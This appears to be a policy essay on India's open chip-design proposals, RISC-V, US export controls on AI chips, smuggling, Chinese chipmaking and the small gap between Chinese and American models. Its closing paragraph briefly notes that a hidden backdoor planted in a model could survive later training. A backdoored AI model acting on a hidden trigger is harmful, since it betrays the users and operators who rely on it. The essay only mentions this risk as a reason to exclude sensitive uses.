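The phrase "open-sourcing chip manufacturing processes" overstates what a process design kit (PDK) provides. A PDK describes what the factory can make, but not how to make it, which depends on temperatures, gases, exposure times and thousands of other settings. Even if a factory published those settings, other manufacturers would still need the machines, many of which come from a few companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, and engineers who have spent years finding out why wafers fail.

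The factories with the most valuable processes have the least reason to share them. In *How non-disclosure agreements hinder chip research*, published in Cursor, the magazine of Eindhoven University of Technology, a researcher named Baltus says a leading manufacturer could lose millions of euros a day if a competitor copied its process. Older factories are losing customers to newer ones and have more to gain from openness. Open kits are therefore mostly available for processes that are decades behind.

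The gap is enormous for AI. Intel made a Pentium 4 in 2002 on a 130-nanometre process, with 55 million transistors on 146 square millimetres. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres. At the Pentium's density they would cover

80,000 ÷ 55 × 146 ≈ 212,000 square millimetres,

or about a fifth of a square metre. SCL's 180-nanometre process is older still.

Even at the older factories, open chip designs still depend on closed software. Linux Magazine's *Changing the Chip Industry* explains that factories insist on a final check with a proprietary tool before they make a chip. acatech, Germany's academy of engineering, sees promise in open design tools for mature processes but finds they can't yet meet every industrial need.

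None of this makes the proposal bad, because Sahu and Kotasthane present it as a way to train engineers and help start-ups. They never claim that it would produce an AI accelerator, so it shouldn't be read as a plan to replace Nvidia.

### What an AI chip needs besides

Memory is one of the less obvious obstacles. To produce each word or part of a word for a single user, a chip running a language model may have to read all of the model's parameters. With 30 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 60 gigabytes. Reading them takes 18 milliseconds with the H100's memory, which delivers about 3,350 gigabytes per second. Ordinary desktop memory, at about 100 gigabytes per second, would take 600 milliseconds, however fast the processor. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate production of the faster memory, and neither RISC-V nor an open PDK would give India a substitute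 for it.

RISC-V does not supply the software either. AI developers have used Nvidia's CUDA since 2007, and a huge amount of code depends on it. Wang (2026) reports in *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* that in July 2026 Alibaba published the software for the Zhenwu accelerators it designs. This may attract outside developers, but Alibaba still has to persuade them to move their work.

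### RISC-V in China and India in 2026

China has gone much further with RISC-V than India has. By October 2026, customers had shipped more than 6 billion chips based on Alibaba's XuanTie processor designs, according to a company figure in TechNode's *Alibaba unveils automotive RISC-V processor IP and roadmap for self-driving and robotics* (2026). The most powerful design, the C950, is a server CPU with a built-in AI engine that can run large Chinese models such as DeepSeek V3. Sharwood (2026), in *Alibaba delivers RISC-V server chip optimized to run China’s top AI models*, judged it years behind Western equivalents. The chip also seems to depend on a foreign factory, since TrendForce's *Alibaba Unveils RISC-V XuanTie C950 CPU for AI Agents* (2026) cites reports that Taiwan's TSMC makes it on a 5-nanometre process.

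Alibaba does not rely on RISC-V's openness for training models. *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its Zhenwu V900, due to enter mass production in early 2027, uses the company's proprietary architecture. This fits CSET's earlier point that an open instruction set matters less for accelerators than for CPUs. It also suggests that RISC-V has so far helped China get round the AI chip rules less than the lawmakers expected.

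India's RISC-V chips could usefully reduce its dependence on foreign designs in everyday electronics, but they don't help a company that wants to train a large model. Darth Sahara's *Индия представила собственный чип на RISC-V* (2026) describes Vihaan-I, a working chip for internet routers that is based on the state-designed VEGA processor and should go on sale in 2027. An earlier Indian-designed chip, from the IIT Madras start-up Mindgrove, had to be made in Taiwan (The Hindu Business Line, *IIT-M start-up Mindgrove Technologies launches first indigenously designed microcontroller chip*, 2024).

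The Indian government now funds AI chips directly. In October 2026 it agreed to give the Bengaluru company BigEndian 1.3 billion rupees towards one, according to IANS's *Govt extends Rs 130 crore support to BigEndian* (2026). That is about $14 million at 90 rupees to the dollar, roughly half of what Sahu and Kotasthane thought a much simpler 65-nanometre design would cost. IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026) reports that a month later S. Krishnan, the country's top IT official, set a target of developing a homegrown GPU in about two years.

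India may find it easier to design a GPU than to manufacture one. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May 2026 that India was concentrating on older manufacturing processes and was not competitive in advanced ones. An Indian-designed GPU fit for training large models would therefore almost certainly come from a foreign factory, and the foreign direct product rule would give BIS the same legal authority over it as over an Nvidia GPU.

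## Whether the controls have held back Chinese AI

Sahu has published little about whether the controls work. His only signed remark on the chips behind a Chinese model seems to be a comparison in the January 2025 article on India's quotas. The article appeared 11 days after the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. To convey how much computing power 320,000 H100s represented, Sahu and Rao wrote that DeepSeek had run a cluster of 10,000 A100s and that, according to reports, it had trained R1 on about 50,000 H100-equivalents. The first number is right, but the second is how many chips DeepSeek may hold, not how many it used to train R1.

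### What DeepSeek trained on

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose engineers described the cluster of 10,000 A100s in a 2024 paper. DeepSeek built R1 from an earlier model, V3, and its technical report says V3 was trained on 2,048 H800s. Gregory Allen of CSIS, in testimony to Congress, cites the total from the same report: 2,788,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. Dividing gives the length of the run:

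2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days.

If DeepSeek had used 50,000 H800s, it would have finished training V3 in about 56 hours. Turning V3 into R1 took far less computation. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that it used about 147,000 further GPU-hours, mostly on 512 H800s.

The figure of 50,000 probably comes from SemiAnalysis, which estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about that many chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. That generation includes the H100 and H800 but also the much weaker H20, which Nvidia made for China. The SemiAnalysis estimate included roughly 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. If the other 30,000 were H20s, each with 15% of an H100's TPP, the total comes to about 24,500 H100-equivalents.

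DeepSeek's published GPU hours leave out failed experiments and earlier research, so the company must have needed many more chips than the 2,048 in the final run. It plausibly has tens of thousands.

Nvidia could legally sell DeepSeek's type of chip, the H800, to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek's success does not show that a strict control would have made no difference. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* attributes part of that success to failures in the early controls. People who say the controls have failed may mean that China still gets advanced chips, that its factories are catching up, or that its models are as good as American ones, and the evidence for these claims varies a good deal.

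### Chips reaching China

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under the 2023 thresholds, which covered processing power but not memory. The H20's memory is faster than the H100's. The table shows the effect in the earlier example, where a chip must read 60 gigabytes of parameters for each word or part of a word. The figures for Huawei's Ascend 910C are approximate.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB/s) | Time to read 60 GB (milliseconds) |
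|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 15 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | 18 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | 12.5 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | 7.5 |
| Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 3,200 | 19 |

The H20 is poor for training large models but good for running them. Running models well became more important with models like R1, which generate thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

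The Trump administration stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). By then Nvidia had written off $5.5 billion of inventory. Beijing then told the big Chinese technology companies to stop buying H20s, saying the chips might contain backdoors. BIS loosened the controls further on 13 January 2026, when it began to review H200 sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*). The H200 is well above the 2023 threshold.

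Chip licences had become something to bargain with, so these reversals are weak evidence of whether officials thought the controls were working. Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, points out that the H20 decision came soon after Beijing cut supplies of critical minerals, and that Trump lowered tariffs at the same time.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, must stay outside the mainland. Although Nvidia's best chips remain off limits, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed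 to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler has pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under criminal investigation in the United States. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that would be about 133,000 chips. Nobody has established how many, if any, entered China.

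Suppliers needed no licence to sell to Megaspeed because on paper it was Singaporean. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, notes that a new Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed three weeks after BIS extended the controls to Chinese-headquartered firms everywhere. Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, then received billions in financing and a commitment from Alibaba as its main customer. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. McGuire, who wants tighter controls, complains that Huang gave no figure for the chips sent to Megaspeed.

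Chinese companies also had a lawful way to use chips they could not import, which was to rent them in Malaysia or elsewhere. BIS's guidance of May 2026 on overseas subsidiaries did not stop this, because it concerned who owned a data centre and not who used it. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers the users. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. In H100s the threshold is

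12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 759.

The threshold is low by the standards of 2026, but a company with 759 H100s could still complete the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 in about five months. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one customer's work across several connected sites. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

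The rule applies worldwide, so it would cover an Indian operator that rented a thousand H100s to a Chinese company. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. India isn't on that list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the same rule to delete most of the unenforced AI Diffusion Framework. BIS issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. McGuire notes that companies may still sell AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States without a licence.

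Chinese companies have found ways round the controls, but they have had to use middlemen, foreign data centres and weaker chips, while American companies can simply order what they need. The controls have therefore very probably left China with fewer advanced chips than it would otherwise have bought. No one can say how many fewer while the smuggling figures are this uncertain.

### What Chinese factories can make

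In 2020 the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, and the company lost access to Taiwan's TSMC, according to a timeline by the Berlin think tank MERICS. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with the Kirin 9000S, a processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC on a 7-nanometre process. SMIC could not buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns in a single pass, so it printed the finest layers in several passes on an older kind of machine. This takes longer and allows more errors.

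The result was better than many people expected. SemiAnalysis' *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* compared one processor core in the Kirin with the same core in a 2022 Qualcomm chip that Samsung had made on a more advanced process. The two cores performed about equally well and used about the same power, partly because Samsung's process was poor.

A phone chip is a much easier thing to make than an AI accelerator, though, because it is smaller. Suppose a wafer has one random defect for every five square centimetres, and any defect ruins the chip it lands on. The share of good chips is e^(−area ÷ 5). For a phone chip of one square centimetre that is 82%. For an accelerator of six square centimetres it is 30%. The same factory would throw away more than two-thirds of its AI chips. (Designers can rescue some by switching off the damaged parts.)

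SMIC has made a little progress since then. In December 2025 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found that Huawei's Kirin 9030 used an improved SMIC process. It is denser than the old one but still well short of TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, which TSMC began mass-producing in 2020.

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output vary. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If all were 910Cs, they would be equivalent to about 160,000 H100s, or roughly one and a half times xAI's Colossus in early 2025. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to double its 910C output to about 600,000 in 2026. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, more than Kessler's maximum. Some of this production was foreign. Officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processor dies for Huawei's shell companies, and each 910C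 uses two. The November 2026 rule gives foreign factories fewer ways to conclude that such an order needs no licence.

Huawei also needs fast memory, and in December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. A shortage of memory could limit Huawei's output even if SMIC improved. BIS also added more chipmaking tools to its list that month and extended the foreign direct product rule to tools made abroad, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. In April 2026, Washington banned equipment exports to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, according to Table.Media's *Chips* (2026). McGuire expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would stop the Dutch company ASML from selling China any of the immersion machines that make multi-pass printing possible.

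Of all the effects claimed for the controls, slower Chinese chipmaking has the best evidence. But the controls also give Huawei a stronger reason to do without foreign suppliers. RUSI's *Huawei's ‘Spare Tyre 2.0’ and the Limits of US Sanctions* cites reports that the company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants 70% of the supply chain to be self-sufficient by 2028. James found in August 2026 that Chinese-made chips already dominated the Chinese market. This is partly a sign of progress and partly a result of two governments keeping the best foreign chips out.

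### Why a narrow gap between models settles little

Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. The Takshashila Institution cites a US House committee's finding, made after R1's release, that China was only about three months behind. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* puts R1 four months after OpenAI's o1, the first prominent reasoning model. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap was still a matter of months in late 2026.

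A developer can trail its rival by only months despite having far fewer chips, because the computing power needed for a given result keeps falling. Epoch AI's researchers have estimated that it halves about every eight months. On that estimate, a developer with half its rival's computing power could match the rival's model eight months later, and one with a tenth would need about 27 months. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that American computing power was perhaps ten to a hundred times China's. If Lin was even roughly right, the Chinese lag should be over two years, but it is much shorter.

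That may mean computing power matters less than American officials supposed, in which case the controls were aimed at the wrong thing. It could also mean that other factors have closed most of the gap, and that the gap would be even smaller if Chinese developers had also had the chips.

Chinese developers may also have improved their models through distillation, in which a developer puts questions to a stronger model and trains its own on the answers. This saves much of the trial and error that went into the stronger model. The House committee raised the possibility that DeepSeek had done this. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that it hadn't deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though text from the web may have contained some. In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million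 exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed around 150,000 of these, less than 1%, to DeepSeek. Anthropic has an interest here, since it supports strict chip controls and sells a competing product. It is unclear how much the exchanges improved the Chinese models. But if distillation helped substantially, part of their performance came indirectly from the American chips used to train the stronger models.

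Published research also helps the follower, since a result is easier to repeat once someone else has shown it can be done. Older stockpiles delay the effect of any control. DeepSeek could keep using its A100s and H800s after BIS changed the rules, so models released in 2024 and early 2025 reflect what Chinese companies could buy in 2022 and 2023.

The comparison also covers only each side's best models. A company short of chips might still produce one excellent model by devoting most of its chips to it, but then lack the capacity to run experiments for the next model or serve customers.

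### The dispute over what the evidence means

The best argument that the controls hurt comes from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Lin said that serving existing customers used up most of Alibaba's computing power, leaving little for research. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. Billions of dollars also passed through Megaspeed, much of it apparently for Chinese customers, who would not have gone to that trouble for chips they could do without.

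Allen concedes some merit in the view that DeepSeek's efficiency showed the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but rejects the further conclusion that developers don't need huge numbers of advanced chips. CSIS still sets a demanding test for success, which would require the United States to prevent large-scale smuggling and keep Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. It expects export controls, at best, to slow Chinese efforts to smuggle chips and develop that alternative.

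Sahu's former colleague Kotasthane takes the opposite side in an April 2026 brief for the Takshashila Institution. Kotasthane accepts that the controls have kept Chinese factories behind, perhaps by two or three years, and that some Chinese AI companies are probably short of computing power. But Kotasthane thinks that having fewer good chips no longer leads to worse AI, because Chinese companies have made up for weaker chips with cheap and plentiful electricity, more efficient model designs and a large supply of engineers. The brief's main evidence is DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi.

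Kotasthane adds that a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, which then has more money and more users to help it improve its chips, while Nvidia loses revenue it would have spent on research. Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) argues more generally that technology bans can leave the targeted country stronger in the long run.

The argument about substitution is the more persuasive half. It fits Huawei's plans and James's account of the Chinese market, although China was subsidising its chip industry years before 2022 and would have continued without the controls. The claim that the link between chips and AI has broken goes too far. DeepSeek got its results with American chips, most of them legally bought, so it is weak evidence about what Chinese companies can do without them. Kotasthane also cites Huawei's 2025 revenue of about 881 billion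 yuan, but that includes phones and telecom equipment, so it is a poor guide to Chinese AI. Even if Chinese developers have adapted to a shortage of chips, it may still have held them back.

Kotasthane argues that it would be bad for India if the controls did succeed. Indian companies can download Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, run them on any suitable hardware and adapt them, which gives them some bargaining power with American suppliers. Kotasthane excludes defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, where a hidden backdoor in a model could survive later training. The reasoning is sound for ordinary commercial use, even if the controls have not failed. If they have slowed Chinese developers, they have also delayed models that Indian companies can use without US permission.
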